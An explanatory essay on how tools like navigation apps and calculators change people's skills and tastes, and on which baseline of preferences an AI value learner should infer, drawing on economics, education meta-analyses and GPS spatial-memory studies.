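# Preferences changed by automation, and which ones a value learner should serve

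## How adopting a tool changes what people choose and want

Automation can change what people want as well as what they do. Someone who hands a task to a calculator, a navigation app or an AI assistant may lose the skill of doing it unaided, and may later lose the wish to do it at all. Suppose a driver who used to find her own way around her city started using a navigation app during two years of work in unfamiliar districts, and still uses it on every trip now that she is back on familiar roads. An observer would conclude from her trips that she prefers the app, but could not tell from them whether she would still rather find her own way if that were as easy as it once was. An AI system meant to serve her wants has to assume an answer.

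The way she formed the habit is plausible. In YouGov's *Navigation Skills* (2025), a poll of 1,181 US adult citizens, 66% said they always or usually use turn-by-turn directions in an area they do not know, compared with 14% in their own community. Her complete reliance is less typical. TaxiPoint's *LOCAL KNOWLEDGE WINS* reports that the RAC, a British motoring organisation, surveyed 1,601 UK drivers and found that 8% use satellite navigation on every journey, 30% on most and 53% occasionally. Of those users, 89% sometimes ignore the directions. The driver here never ignores them, which keeps the arithmetic below simple.

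### Value learners and baselines

A value learner is an AI system that infers what people want from their choices, statements or feedback and then acts on it. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, discusses hypothetical systems, but drivers already use a more limited system of this kind. Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, describe a system that infers from people's routes how they trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and then recommends routes to match. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary planning starts with the reward function and looks for the best behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026), in their survey of such methods, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*,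 report that the Google Maps system fitted 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and that route quality improved by 16 to 24%.

The system recovers a revealed preference, which is a preference inferred from what someone chooses, not from what she says. Each revealed preference is tied to the time of the choice. The driver's pre-adoption preferences are what she wanted before she started using the app, and her post-adoption preferences are what she wants after using it long enough for it to have changed her. The baseline is the set of preferences, specified by time or by condition, against which a value learner judges outcomes.

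A designer can choose the baseline without noticing. Barnes and colleagues trained their system on trips made while the app was actively navigating, so every trip came from someone who had already adopted the tool. The inputs describe roads (travel time, distance, surface, speed limit), so the fitted reward cannot represent whatever a driver gets out of finding the way herself. This design is sensible for recommending a route to a driver who has asked for one, but it would be a poor guide to whether she would be better off asking less often.

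### Three changes behind the same behaviour

The driver may have kept using the app because her skill has faded and the task is now harder without it, while her tastes have stayed the same. Losing a skill through lack of practice after a tool takes over is called deskilling.

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, gave the classic account of how skill can change behaviour without any change in taste. The economist Alfred Marshall had remarked that the more good music people hear, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker answered that the taste need not change. Listening builds skill, so an hour of music yields more appreciation. This lowers the "shadow price" of appreciation, meaning the time and other resources the listener needs to produce it, and people consume more of it as a result. The same mechanism in reverse fits the driver.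 Her skill at finding her own way declines with each month on the app, so the shadow price of doing it rises and she does it less.

In a taste change, the driver comes to value finding her own way less, and would still value it less if she regained her old skill. Some taste changes produce what philosophers call adaptive preferences, which are preferences that have shifted to fit a person's options or circumstances.

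Her surroundings may also have changed while she stayed the same. People can come to design roads, jobs and deadlines around the tool. A dispatcher who plans deliveries around the app's arrival times penalises anyone who navigates by memory, even if she does it well and enjoys it. Public bodies also adjust, and the UK's practical driving test has included the use of satellite navigation since December 2017, according to Motor Finance Online.

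Economists have often favoured the first of these readings. Stigler and Becker proposed treating tastes as stable and looking for hidden prices whenever behaviour shifts, though they granted that this thesis could not be proved directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives several reasons to think that tastes change. Appetites vary with hormones and age, most people can remember wanting different things, and self-restraint is hard to explain if a person's motivations cannot change. Skill loss is enough to explain everything the driver does, but this does not show that her tastes stayed the same, because her behaviour would look the same if they had changed.

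### The driver's scores

We can illustrate this with invented scores for each way of travelling, in points per month. Arriving is worth 8. Finding her own way takes effort, which subtracts 4, but doing it herself is worth 5 to her, so before the app her own way scores 8 − 4 + 5 = 9. Following the app scores 8, because it takes no effort but gives her no such satisfaction, so she finds her own way.

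After her years on the app, the effort of doing it herself has risen to 7. Her own way now scores 8 − 7 + 5 = 6 against the app's 8, so she follows the app even though her tastes haven't changed. Suppose her tastes then change too. Doing it herself is now worth only 1 to her, and she has come to enjoy not having to concentrate, which adds 2 to the app's score. Her own way now scores 8 − 7 + 1 = 2, and the app scores 8 + 2 = 10.

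| State | Effort | Worth of doing it herself | Worth of spared attention | Her own way | The app |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the app | 4 | 5 | 0 | 9 | 8 |
| Skill faded, old tastes | 7 | 5 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Skill faded, new tastes | 7 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Retrained, old tastes | 4 | 5 | 0 | 9 | 8 |
| Retrained, new tastes | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |

The driver arrives either way, so the 8 points for arriving don't affect the comparison. Her attachment to the task is the value she places on finding her own way minus the value she places on spared attention, and she finds her own way whenever this exceeds the effort. Her attachment is 5 under her old tastes and −1 under her new ones. She adopted the app, despite preferring to find her own way, because the effort was above 5 in districts she did not know. By the time she returned to familiar roads, her skill had faded and the effort there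 was above 5 too. Her reliance had become a case of lock-in, a state that persists after the conditions that produced it have gone, because leaving it has become difficult or unwanted.

With effort at 7, her use of the app shows only that her attachment is below 7. It could be 5 or −1, so observing more trips can't show whether only her skill has faded or her tastes have changed too. Her skill is just as hard to observe. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) describes two AI users who behave identically today, but one retains the expertise from years of independent practice and the other has lost it.

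Real people are less consistent than this driver, but how often they choose each option still doesn't reveal whether effort or taste explains their choices. In the standard model that Rawat and Rust survey, choices have a random element, and the odds of choosing one option over another depend on the difference between their values. If one point is the unit of that randomness, a driver with a gap of 2 points would find her own way about 12% of the time, and one with a gap of 8 points about one time in 3,000. An observer could tell these gaps apart by watching for long enough. But a driver with her old tastes whose effort had risen to 13 would also have a gap of 8, so she would find her own way just as rarely.

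Economists and computer scientists call this the identification problem. Choices reveal only differences in value, and many reward functions fit the same behaviour equally well. Analysts usually address this by assuming they already know the reward for one option. Rawat and Rust point out that if the assumption is wrong, the model can fit the observed behaviour perfectly but recover the wrong rewards and mispredict what people will do once conditions change.

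### An offer of free retraining

People can also change the conditions on purpose. Suppose someone offers the driver a free course that would bring her effort back down to 4. With her old tastes she accepts, because her own way would then score 9 against the tool's 8, but with her new tastes she refuses, because it would score 5 against 10. Her tastes now affect her choice because the course lowers the effort that her attachment must exceed. An effort of 7 is more than both her old attachment of 5 and her new one of −1, while an effort of 4 lies between them.

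The trick works because reward functions that are indistinguishable in one environment can predict different behaviour in another. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that an observer can identify an agent's rewards, up to a constant, by watching it in two environments that work differently enough.

Children of five and six already understand that choices depend on cost as well as liking. *I'd do anything for a cookie (but I won't do that)* (Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues, 2014) starts from the same split as the driver's scores, with utility as reward minus cost. Sixteen children watched a puppet choose between two treats. It took one when both were on a low box, but took the other when its first choice was on a tall box that it found hard to climb. Although the puppet had picked each treat once, 12 of the 16 children named the one it took when both were equally easy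 to reach as its favourite. In another experiment, the children knew which treat a puppet liked better and were asked to place the two treats to find out whether it could climb. Fourteen of 16 put the favourite on the tall box, so that the puppet's choice would show whether it could climb. Retraining removes the extra cost for the driver, as the low box did for the first puppet, so the driver's choice better reflects liking.

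The offer gives a cleaner answer when she accepts than when she refuses. Acceptance means that her attachment is still above 4, although it may have slipped a little from 5. A refusal could have several sources besides taste:

- Her surroundings may be at fault. If a dispatcher's deadlines cost her 2 points a month whenever she navigates unaided, her own way scores 7 against 8 even with full skill and old tastes, and retraining is no use to her.
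- A course that is free in money still takes time, and with her old tastes she stands to gain only one point a month from it.
- She may doubt that it will work. If she expects her effort to settle at 6, she expects a score of 7 and declines.

A more careful version would relax the deadlines, retrain her, and then let her choose. It would still be imperfect, because weeks of practice might revive a taste she had lost.

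Asking her would be easier. In the YouGov poll, 59% said they enjoy reading maps, and 79% disagreed that it is not important to them to know where they are. These answers are evidence of taste, and they come from a population in which most people turn on directions in unfamiliar places. They do not measure how much effort the enjoyment is worth, and the choice between 6 and 8 depends on that.

The retraining offer distinguishes the two drivers on both mentalist and behaviourist views of preference. Mentalists hold that preferences are states of mind and that different states can lead to the same act. Some economists would object that there is no difference to find. On the behaviourist view described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, preferences are only patterns in choice, so the driver who follows the app prefers the app. But accepting or refusing a course is a choice, so a behaviourist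 who counts the choices a driver would make, as well as those she has made, must also distinguish the two drivers.

### Why a value learner needs a baseline

A value learner in the car could keep giving directions, or it could suggest the course and leave the directions off on roads she used to know. If only her skill has changed, her earlier and present tastes are the same, so the system can go by either, and retraining takes her from 8 points to 9. If her tastes have changed as well, going back to finding her own way gains her one point by her old tastes but loses her five by her new ones.

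Continuing to give the driver directions is the best policy by her new tastes and the worse one by her old, so leaving things as they are still favors one set of tastes over the other. Averaging the two with equal weights gives the app 9 and finding her own way after retraining 7, but the weights are a baseline too, and they assume that a point measures the same thing before and after her tastes changed. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) call selecting a target among changing preferences a normative choice, and argue that developers who train a system on a single fixed reward make that choice implicitly. Often the choice depends on when the data were collected. Ratings collected once, before the driver took up the app, would preserve her old tastes, while ratings collected trip by trip would shift with her to the new ones.

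A value learner could take as its baseline the driver's preferences before she adopted the navigation app, or her preferences afterward. It could also use what she would want now if she had never adopted the app. That may differ from what she wanted before, since ten years of traffic might have dulled her pleasure in finding her own way. The remaining candidate is what she would endorse on reflection. Philosophers speak of ideally considered preferences, those a person would have after deliberating thoroughly and calmly, with all the relevant information and no errors of reasoning. For the driver, that might mean spending a month with the app and a month without it, with her skill restored, and then having time to think it over.

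## Calculators in schools

The driver could find her own way before she had an app, so she could tell a value learner what she preferred then. But most people who rely on calculators today started using them while learning arithmetic. Calculators reached classrooms in the 1970s, and researchers have since run well over a hundred studies comparing pupils who used them with those who did not. The researchers measured pupils' skills far more thoroughly than their preferences.

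### Arithmetic skill

Hembree (1984), in *Model for meta-analysis of research in education*, combined 79 research reports covering kindergarten through high school by converting their results to a common scale and averaging them. In a typical study, one group of pupils used calculators in ordinary mathematics lessons while another group covered the same material without them. Hembree and his supervisor, Donald Dessart, published the findings in 1986.

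The common scale is the effect size, which is the calculator group's average score minus the comparison group's, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread). With an effect size of 0.2, the average pupil in the calculator group would outscore about 58% of the comparison group.

Ellington (2000), in *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators on Precollege Students in Mathematics Classes*, repeated the exercise, also under Dessart, on 53 studies from 1984 to 2000. Her published version of 2003 covered 54. Hodgen, Foster and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three*, compared the two published analyses in a review for two British charities, the Education Endowment Foundation and the Nuffield Foundation. They report these average effects:

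| Outcome | Hembree and Dessart, 1986 | Ellington, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation, on tests without calculators | 0.14 | −0.02 |
| Calculation, on tests with calculators | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Problem solving | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Attitude to mathematics | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The tests taken without calculators give the most direct evidence on deskilling. Pupils who had learned with calculators did about as well on these tests as pupils who had learned without them. They did better on the calculation tests that allowed calculators, which is less surprising because they could use them for the arithmetic.

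Some losses in skill don't show in the averages. Hembree found that sustained calculator use appeared to damage basic skills in Grade 4, when pupils are nine or ten, and Hodgen and colleagues give the effect as −0.15 across seven studies. Ellington found no significant effect on the basic skills of mixed-ability classes up to Grade 5, but she pooled six years of schooling, so a drop in one year might not show. Low-ability pupils in her analysis calculated better on paper after using calculators (0.30). High-ability pupils may have calculated worse (−0.31), although those results varied too much for a firm test. Graphing calculators, which can plot functions, had an effect of −0.27 on paper calculation. These figures don't fully support her general conclusion that pupils of all abilities keep their paper skills with every type of calculator.

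Deskilling also takes time, and most of the studies in Ellington's analysis tested pupils straight after the lessons. Only four results measured how well pupils retained basic skills on a later test without calculators. These averaged −0.14 (confidence interval −0.39 to 0.11), which is compatible with a moderate loss or a slight gain.

Hodgen and colleagues concluded that calculators do not generally hinder arithmetic, and they rated the evidence as strong. They advised that primary pupils should not use calculators every day, but that secondary pupils should have freer access. In international test data from 2007, Year 5 pupils (aged 9 and 10) did worse in countries that did not restrict calculators than in countries that restricted or banned them. Year 9 pupils (aged 13 and 14) did better in countries without restrictions than in countries with a ban. Countries differ in many other ways,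 so this is weak evidence about the effect of calculators. A five-year English study found lower attainment both among pupils who rarely had access to a calculator and among those who had access on most days.

### Practice without the calculator

In a typical study, both groups had ordinary mathematics lessons and one group also used calculators, so the meta-analyses don't show what happens when calculators replace practice.

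Research on arithmetic fluency gives reason to expect a loss in that case. *What the Science of Learning Teaches Us About Arithmetic Fluency* (McNeil, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) argues that memorisation and thinking strategies support each other. It recommends teaching strategies explicitly and having children practise recalling answers from memory, with time limits only once they are accurate. McNeil told Education Week (2026) that most people in the field already say children need both memorisation and strategies, but that this gives teachers little to act on. Pupils with strong fluency are also better equipped to learn algebra and solve word problems, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Science Explains How Children Best Learn Math*.

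A calculator could interfere with this practice. Trying to recall an answer makes it easier to recall later, which psychologists call the testing effect. Pyke, Bourque and LeFevre (2018), in *Expediting arithmetic automaticity*, point out that learners may not try to recall an answer if they can get it another way. They expected learners to try more often when the other way was inefficient. On that reasoning, a quick calculator would displace more practice than a slow one.

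Furst (2025), in *Calculators as a case study for GenAI adoption in education*, goes further and concludes that children should become fluent before they use calculators. Furst reads the review by McNeil and colleagues as showing that handing work to a tool improves performance now but weakens retention later. The Grade 4 result and the thin data on retention give this caution some support. But if early access were harmful in itself, the pupils in the meta-analyses should have done clearly worse when working on paper, and on average they did not. Calculators seem to do little harm as long as pupils still have to work out and recall plenty of answers themselves.

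### Liking mathematics and wanting to calculate

The evidence on attitude is mixed, despite the matching figures of 0.19 and 0.20. Roberts (1980) reviewed 34 studies in *The Impact of Electronic Calculators on Educational Performance* and found no support for a change in general attitudes to mathematics. Four years later, Hembree found better attitudes among calculator users, especially towards their own mathematical ability.

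Ellington reported better attitudes in the abstract of her dissertation, but in her detailed results only graphing calculators showed a clear gain, of 0.38 across seven results. Across all types of calculator, the average effect was 0.05 up to Grade 8 and 0.11 in high school, and she could not distinguish either from zero. The effect on attitude is probably small, and there is no sign in these reviews that calculators put pupils off mathematics.

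Liking mathematics is also different from wanting to calculate. A pupil may enjoy the subject more because the calculator spares her the arithmetic. Her attitude score would then rise as her wish to do sums herself declined. Motivation to learn mathematics would have been a slightly better measure of that wish, but Ellington found only two results on it, too few to analyse.

### The Calculator-Aware Number project

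Pupils' choices when a calculator is available are better evidence of what they want. The Calculator-Aware Number (CAN) project made calculators available to pupils in 15 primary schools in England and Wales between 1986 and 1992, according to *Should primary school children be 'calculator aware' or 'calculator beware'?* (Boorman, 2015). *Exploit what we CAN do*, in the British education magazine Tes, describes the project's first guidelines, which dropped the standard written methods, gave children free access to calculators from an early age, and encouraged mental calculation.

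Ken Ruthven, a researcher in mathematics education, later compared pupils who had used calculators throughout primary school under this curriculum with pupils from other schools. Hodgen and colleagues report that the project pupils understood arithmetic better, were more fluent, and used mental methods more often and calculators less often. The benefits were less clear at younger ages. NRICH, a mathematics education website, reports that in the first years of school CAN pupils performed as well as the others overall, but more of them were at the extremes of achievement. Boorman also describes an Australian project with over 1,000 young children, in which those familiar with calculators were better at mental computation.

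The CAN schools differed from the comparison schools in their teaching as well as in their free access to calculators. Their teachers taught pupils to break numbers into easier parts and expected them to regulate their own calculator use. In the comparison schools, daily rounds of rapid questions presented mental calculation, in Ruthven's words, as "something to be done quickly or abandoned". His follow-up shows that children can grow up with calculators always available and still prefer to work in their heads, but it can't separate the effect of the calculators from that of the teaching.

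Pupils may have chosen mental calculation because they were good at it or because they liked it, and as with the driver, the choice alone doesn't show which. CAN lessons probably made mental calculation easier by making pupils more fluent. They may also have made pupils like it more, since Boorman reports that project children saw solving problems mentally as a challenge.

Pupils outside the project could be just as unlikely to use a calculator. In 1997 the national tests for 11-year-olds included a special calculator paper, and Tes' *Pupils plus calculators equal big nothing* (1998) reports that most pupils ignored the calculator and used pencil and paper. Tes took this as proof that they could not cope with calculators. That may be right, but pupils who ignored the calculator do not seem to have depended on it.

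### England's restrictions

Official opinion had once been relaxed about calculators. The Cockcroft Report of 1982, quoted by NRICH, found strong evidence that they had not harmed basic computation. In 1987 a government working group on the new national curriculum recommended leaving out targets for written multiplication and division. Boorman explains that the Secretary of State departed from this advice, warning teachers about the risks of calculators and giving written methods more emphasis. The tests for 11-year-olds still allowed calculators in the second written paper, according to Tes' *Cool calm calculating*.

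The rules tightened after 2011, when the schools minister, Nick Gibb, called for a review of calculator use. Angier, in *From soundbite to sound practice*, quotes his view that children "shouldn’t be reaching for a gadget" for every simple sum. In December 2012 the government banned calculators from mathematics tests for 11-year-olds, and the minister Elizabeth Truss said children were using them "too much, too soon". The 2013 curriculum delayed calculators until near the end of key stage 2, which finishes at age 11, and then allowed them only for pupils whose written and mental arithmetic was secure. The revised GCSE, which pupils take at 16, allowed calculators in two of its three papers.

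With these rules, the government set a baseline for people whose preferences had not yet formed. A seven-year-old has no settled view on whether to multiply by hand, so ministers had no such preference to defer to. Their standard was a person who can calculate unaided and then decides when to use a machine. A good argument for this standard is that teaching arithmetic first keeps both ways of working open. Someone who can do arithmetic can learn to use a basic calculator in an afternoon, but someone who has only used a calculator may need years to learn arithmetic.

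The evidence supports that aim better than it supports the ban. Gibb worried about habit as well as skill, but the CAN pupils, who had used calculators throughout primary school, turned to them less often than other children did. Banning calculators in the exam may also drive them out of lessons where they would help. Boorman notes that Ruthven found significant changes in how CAN schools taught after national tests were introduced. The results for nine- and ten-year-olds do favour some restraint, but schools can limit calculator use without ending it. In *What maths teachers need to know about pupils using calculators*, the Education Endowment Foundation compared calculators to dictionaries, which pupils should know how to use even though they generally do without them in spelling tests. It did not say directly whether ministers had been right.

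### Adults and long division

The school studies cannot confirm the much larger claim that calculators have taken away adults' desire to calculate, because they followed pupils and hardly measured motivation. Tes mentions a survey from before the CAN project which showed that people at work had largely abandoned the written methods they learned at school, in favour of calculators or whatever method suited the task. But they may never have enjoyed those methods, so the survey doesn't show that they lost a desire to calculate.

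Suppose a clerk values the answer to a division at 8 points, and working it out on paper takes 4 points of effort and gives her no satisfaction. Paper scores 4 and a calculator scores 8, so she switches the day she gets a calculator, while her skill is still intact. Years later her skill has faded, the effort has risen to 7, and paper scores only 1. She never wanted to do division by hand for its own sake, so only her skill has changed. Even offering her free retraining would not reveal this history. If she refused, an observer would learn that her attachment to doing division by hand is low now, but would still need evidence from before she had the calculator to know whether it had ever been higher.

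It is reasonable for someone like the clerk to be indifferent to long division when there is an easier way to get the answer. Angier asks why teachers sometimes expect pupils to work out 34,783 ÷ 17 by hand but never the square root of 10. Few people would say they had lost something by leaving the square root to a machine, and the division seems no different.

Indifference to a skill does more harm when the skill supports something else the person wants. The Education Endowment Foundation gives the example of 4271.3 × 289.6. Someone who sees that this is roughly 4,000 × 300, or 1.2 million, will know that she has mistyped if the display shows about 123,000. She needs number facts and a sense of scale for this, but not long division. An adult loses little by forgetting the written method, but if she stops caring whether she can estimate, she loses her means of catching such errors. Some people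 also enjoyed long division. If they no longer do, they have lost something by their earlier tastes, even if they don't miss it.

### Children who never had the skill

A child who has used a calculator from the start has no earlier preference about long division, because she could never do it before she had the tool. A value learner that treated this absence as indifference would be attributing to her a view she never expressed. Her present choices are a poor substitute, because she has tried only one of the options.

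An observer would also learn less from offering the child lessons than from offering them to the driver. The driver remembered finding her own way and could judge whether she wanted to do it again, but the child would have to guess what being good at arithmetic is like, and the lessons would help form her taste for it.

A value learner could instead ask what she would want if she had learned arithmetic first. Ruthven's comparison suggests that the answer depends on how she was taught. Both groups of pupils learned arithmetic, but they differed in how often they chose to do it in their heads. A child taught mental calculation through daily races might be glad to leave it to a machine, while the same child might have preferred to do it herself if her teachers had shown her how to break numbers into parts. Someone has to decide which kind of schooling to imagine before her hypothetical preferences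 can be used as a baseline.

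## Navigation apps

Many people who follow a navigation app learned to find their way without one, unlike children who grow up with calculators, so researchers can look for a decline in their ability to navigate. Researchers have also asked people whether they enjoy exploring.

### Mental maps and learned turns

People can find their way without a device by two methods, spatial memory and stimulus-response (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020, *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*). A traveller who uses spatial memory learns where landmarks lie relative to one another and builds a mental map. A traveller who uses stimulus-response learns to make a particular turn at a particular place, such as left at the church. A series of these turns will get her to work without much thought, but it is little use if she starts from somewhere else. The mental map depends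 on the hippocampus, and learned turns depend on the caudate nucleus, a brain region that also supports habits such as riding a bicycle. Damage to either region impairs the method that depends on it and spares the other.

Following an app resembles the stimulus-response method. The driver hears an instruction to turn left in 500 metres and turns left, without needing to notice landmarks or keep track of where she is. Popular Science's *Navigating with GPS is making our brains lazy* describes an experiment by the neuroscientist Hugo Spiers and his colleagues. Activity in the hippocampus rose and fell with the complexity of the streets when people chose their own route, but not when they followed directions.

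The resemblance isn't exact, because a driver who obeys an instruction may not remember the turn. Dahmani and Bohbot cite an experiment by Ishikawa and colleagues in which people walked six routes with GPS, with a paper map, or unaided after a guide had shown them the way once. The GPS group was worse than the guided group at pointing back to the start and at drawing the route. So people learn less about a place when GPS leads them through it. The separate question that matters for deskilling is whether years of using GPS also make people worse at learning places without it.

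### The Montreal drivers

Dahmani and Bohbot tested 50 healthy adults aged 19 to 35 who drove at least four days a week in Montreal. They interviewed each person in detail to estimate lifetime hours of GPS use. Participants also rated how often they relied on GPS and how dependent on it they felt. They then navigated two virtual mazes without guidance. Landmarks such as mountains and trees surrounded each maze.

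In one maze, twelve paths led out from a central platform. Participants saw two neighbouring paths at a time and learned which of them hid an object. The experimenters then paired the paths differently and left the objects where they were. Someone who had learned that an object lay a little to the right of the pyramids could still find it, but someone who had learned to go left on seeing the pyramids would tend to choose the wrong path. Everyone had two attempts at the new pairs, so they could learn from their mistakes.

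The other maze had eight paths. Participants collected objects from four of them while barriers closed off the rest, then looked for the remaining objects once the barriers were gone. Afterwards they drew a map of the maze and explained how they had solved it. The researchers scored how much each participant had relied on landmarks.

Thirteen of the 50 repeated the tests about three years later. The table gives the correlations with GPS use, where −1 would mean that scores fell at a constant rate as hours rose and 0 would mean no relationship. The follow-up column relates hours of GPS use since the first visit to the change in each score, after adjusting for starting score and earlier GPS use. A dagger marks the results the researchers counted as significant.

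| Measure | Lifetime GPS hours, 50 drivers | GPS hours since first visit, 13 drivers |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs, first attempt | −0.22† | 0.05 |
| New pairs, second attempt | −0.08 | −0.68† |
| Accuracy of drawn map | −0.22† | −0.52† |
| Reliance on a landmark strategy | −0.20† | −0.27 |
| Landmarks used | −0.21† | −0.32† |
| Landmarks noticed | −0.26† | −0.57 |

The correlations among the 50 drivers are small. A correlation of −0.22 means GPS hours account for about 5% of the variation in scores. The researchers used one-sided intervals, a lenient standard, and 9 of the 33 correlations for the whole group met it. None of the five marked in the first column would pass a conventional two-sided test, which requires a correlation of about 0.28 with 50 people. One prediction also failed. If heavy GPS users depended less on landmarks, they should have had less trouble in a final round of the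 eight-path maze, where a wall hid the landmarks. Errors in that round showed no relationship with GPS hours.

The follow-up correlations are much larger, but they come from 13 people, and the interval around −0.68 runs from −0.91 to −0.10. They also don't match the earlier pattern closely. Among the 50, heavier users did worse on their first attempt at the new pairs but not their second, while in the follow-up the decline showed only on the second. The most consistent result is that heavier users drew worse maps.

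Dahmani and Bohbot concluded that GPS use probably caused the decline in spatial memory. They used a questionnaire on sense of direction to argue against the alternative, that poor navigators use GPS more. If people turned to GPS to make up for a poor sense of direction, heavier users should rate theirs lower, but the correlation between self-ratings and lifetime hours of GPS use was 0.07. People who felt dependent on GPS did rate themselves lower (−0.58), and the researchers adjusted for this when they analysed dependence. In the follow-up, they found no sign that heavier users had come to rate themselves lower.

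One weakness of this argument is that self-ratings were a poor guide to performance in the mazes. They had no relationship with any measure in the eight-path maze. In the twelve-path maze, people who rated themselves highly learned faster but did worse on the new pairs. A driver could therefore be bad at building mental maps, or uninterested in building them, without thinking she had a poor sense of direction. In the follow-up, the correlation between GPS hours and change in self-rating had an interval from −0.92 to 0.98, which is consistent with almost any correlation. Dahmani and Bohbot caution against strong conclusions and ask for a larger replication.

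The scores also make it hard to separate skill from desire. Participants could solve either maze by either method, so a low score might mean that someone couldn't build a mental map or that she didn't bother to. Among the 17 people who had used the landmark method in the eight-path maze, heavier GPS users noticed fewer landmarks (−0.37), but no other difference was significant.

### Larger studies of skill

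*GPS use and navigation ability* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 23 studies and pooled the results of 18. GPS use was associated with poorer knowledge of the environment, such as where landmarks lie (a correlation of −0.18, with an interval from −0.28 to −0.08), and with a lower self-rated sense of direction (−0.25). For wayfinding (choosing and following a route to a destination), the pooled correlation was 0.07, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.41, which is compatible with a moderate harm or a large benefit.

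The wayfinding result is nearly useless as evidence on deskilling. Eight of the nine wayfinding experiments tested people while they were using GPS, like the arithmetic tests that allowed calculators. In the exception, by Fajnerová and colleagues, people used smart glasses with GPS navigation for around three hours a week over three months, with no significant effect on their wayfinding. Three months is short, and the reviewers rated the study at high risk of bias.

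They rated five of the 23 studies that way, and another eleven at moderate risk. Researchers often failed to report whether their tasks measured navigation reliably. Unlike Dahmani and Bohbot, Miola and colleagues think cause runs both ways, with weaker navigators using GPS more and losing further ability as a result. Only two of the studies followed people over time, so the review can't show how much each direction contributes.

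Some later work supports the link with learning a layout. In *How is GPS used?*, Topete, He and colleagues (2024) had 61 people learn the positions of eight buildings on a virtual campus. Those who depended more on GPS in general tended to do worse (a correlation of −0.34), but the correlation with using turn-by-turn directions was smaller and not significant.

The largest study found no significant association between reliance on GPS and wayfinding ability. In *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation*, Yavuz, He and colleagues (2024) tested just over 800 US adults with *Sea Hero Quest*, a mobile game in which the player studies a map, closes it, and steers a boat to a series of checkpoints from memory. Earlier research had shown that scores in the game predict how well people find their way in real cities. The researchers measured how far each player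 travelled and adjusted for skill with the controls. One of them was Spiers, whose scans had shown the hippocampus doing less during guided trips, a result that might lead one to expect poorer wayfinding in people who rely on GPS.

A sample of 800 would easily have revealed a correlation of −0.2, so chance probably doesn't explain the difference from the Montreal result. The difference in tasks is a better explanation. *Sea Hero Quest* gives players a map before they set off, whereas the Montreal drivers had to build their own from what they saw along the way. Heavy GPS users may be worse at building a map but not at using one. Yavuz and colleagues also asked about reliance over the past month, which is a weaker measure of habit than lifetime hours.

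In *Habitual Use of Navigation Systems Impairs Spatial Learning Depending on Navigation Strategy*, Ying, Hilton and Fabrikant (2026) had 45 pedestrians walk two routes on real streets in an unfamiliar area on three separate days, either with a mobile map or by following an experimenter. Habitual users of navigation systems learned the routes less well, but only if they relied on a map-based strategy. They learned the overall layout less well only when using the mobile map. This suggests that they can still learn a layout, and that part of the problem is how they attend to their surroundings while using a device. With 45 people split into subgroups, though, such differences can easily arise by chance.

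Heavy GPS users are probably somewhat worse at learning the layout of new places, and GPS may be part of the cause. There is no good evidence that they are worse at getting to a destination. These studies tested people in places they had only just seen. A driver's knowledge of roads she used to know is different, and none of the studies measured how quickly it fades when she follows the app on those roads.

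### Pleasure in exploring, and anxiety about getting lost

Evidence on desire is more limited. Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a self-report measure of GPS uses*, gave 200 people, most of them young adults, a questionnaire on pleasure in exploring and confidence in finding their way. People who scored higher used GPS less for reaching destinations (−0.21) and slightly more for exploring, such as finding new places to visit (0.19). They also felt much less dependent on it (−0.67).

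The questionnaire is poor at separating taste from skill because it adds the two together. One item is about enjoying new routes to familiar places, which is a taste, and another is about feeling able to get to an appointment in an unfamiliar part of town, which is confidence in a skill. A driver who still loved exploring but had lost her confidence would score in the middle, as would a confident driver who no longer enjoyed exploring.

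The link between pleasure or confidence and everyday GPS use is also fragile. Once Miola and colleagues controlled for gender, age, felt dependence and performance on a map task, pleasure and confidence no longer predicted how much people used GPS to reach destinations. Participants also kept a diary of their GPS use for ten days, and their entries did not correlate significantly with their questionnaire answers about how they used it.

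Across Topete and colleagues' online and in-person studies, 249 people gave separate ratings of their dependence on GPS, anxiety about navigating, tendency to explore and sense of direction. People who depended more on GPS were more anxious about navigating (0.43), explored less (−0.28) and rated their sense of direction lower (−0.56).

The published correlations imply that the link between dependence and exploring falls to about zero when people with the same self-rated sense of direction are compared. On these figures, dependent users explore less because they feel less able to, with no sign of a separate loss of interest. That would fit exploring having become harder for them better than it would fit a change in their tastes. It is far from proof, because someone who never liked exploring gets little practice at it, so her tastes may have caused her poor sense of direction.

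The link between dependence and anxiety remains after the same adjustment, at about 0.2. Anxiety is hard to classify. Like effort, it makes finding one's own way unpleasant, and if practice relieved it, the person might discover that she liked navigating as much as ever. But if she regained her skill and still dreaded setting off without the app, it would be hard to say that her preference itself had stayed the same.

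All these figures are correlations among people who answered the questions at one time. People who dislike navigating or worry about getting lost have good reason to choose the app, and this would produce the same correlations even if GPS had never changed anyone's tastes. A study of taste change would have to ask people how much they enjoy finding their way before they adopt the app and again afterwards, and none of these did. The Montreal follow-up comes closest. Its 13 drivers came to rely on GPS more over three years but did not report feeling significantly more dependent on it. But the questions about dependence covered matters such as getting lost and feeling anxious, and a driver who has neither problem may still have stopped enjoying the drive.

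### Person and device as one system

So far the comparison has been between people without their devices, and Mingon, Gillett and Sutton (2026) object to judging navigation this way in *Being Where?*. They argue that people find their way as part of a larger system that includes tools, social practices and the places themselves. Human spatial memory was a patchwork long before GPS, and it always relied on things outside the head. On this view, a test without the device measures one component of the system, and a low score need not mean that the whole system works worse. One could go further and say that the skill has moved into the combination of person and device rather than been lost.

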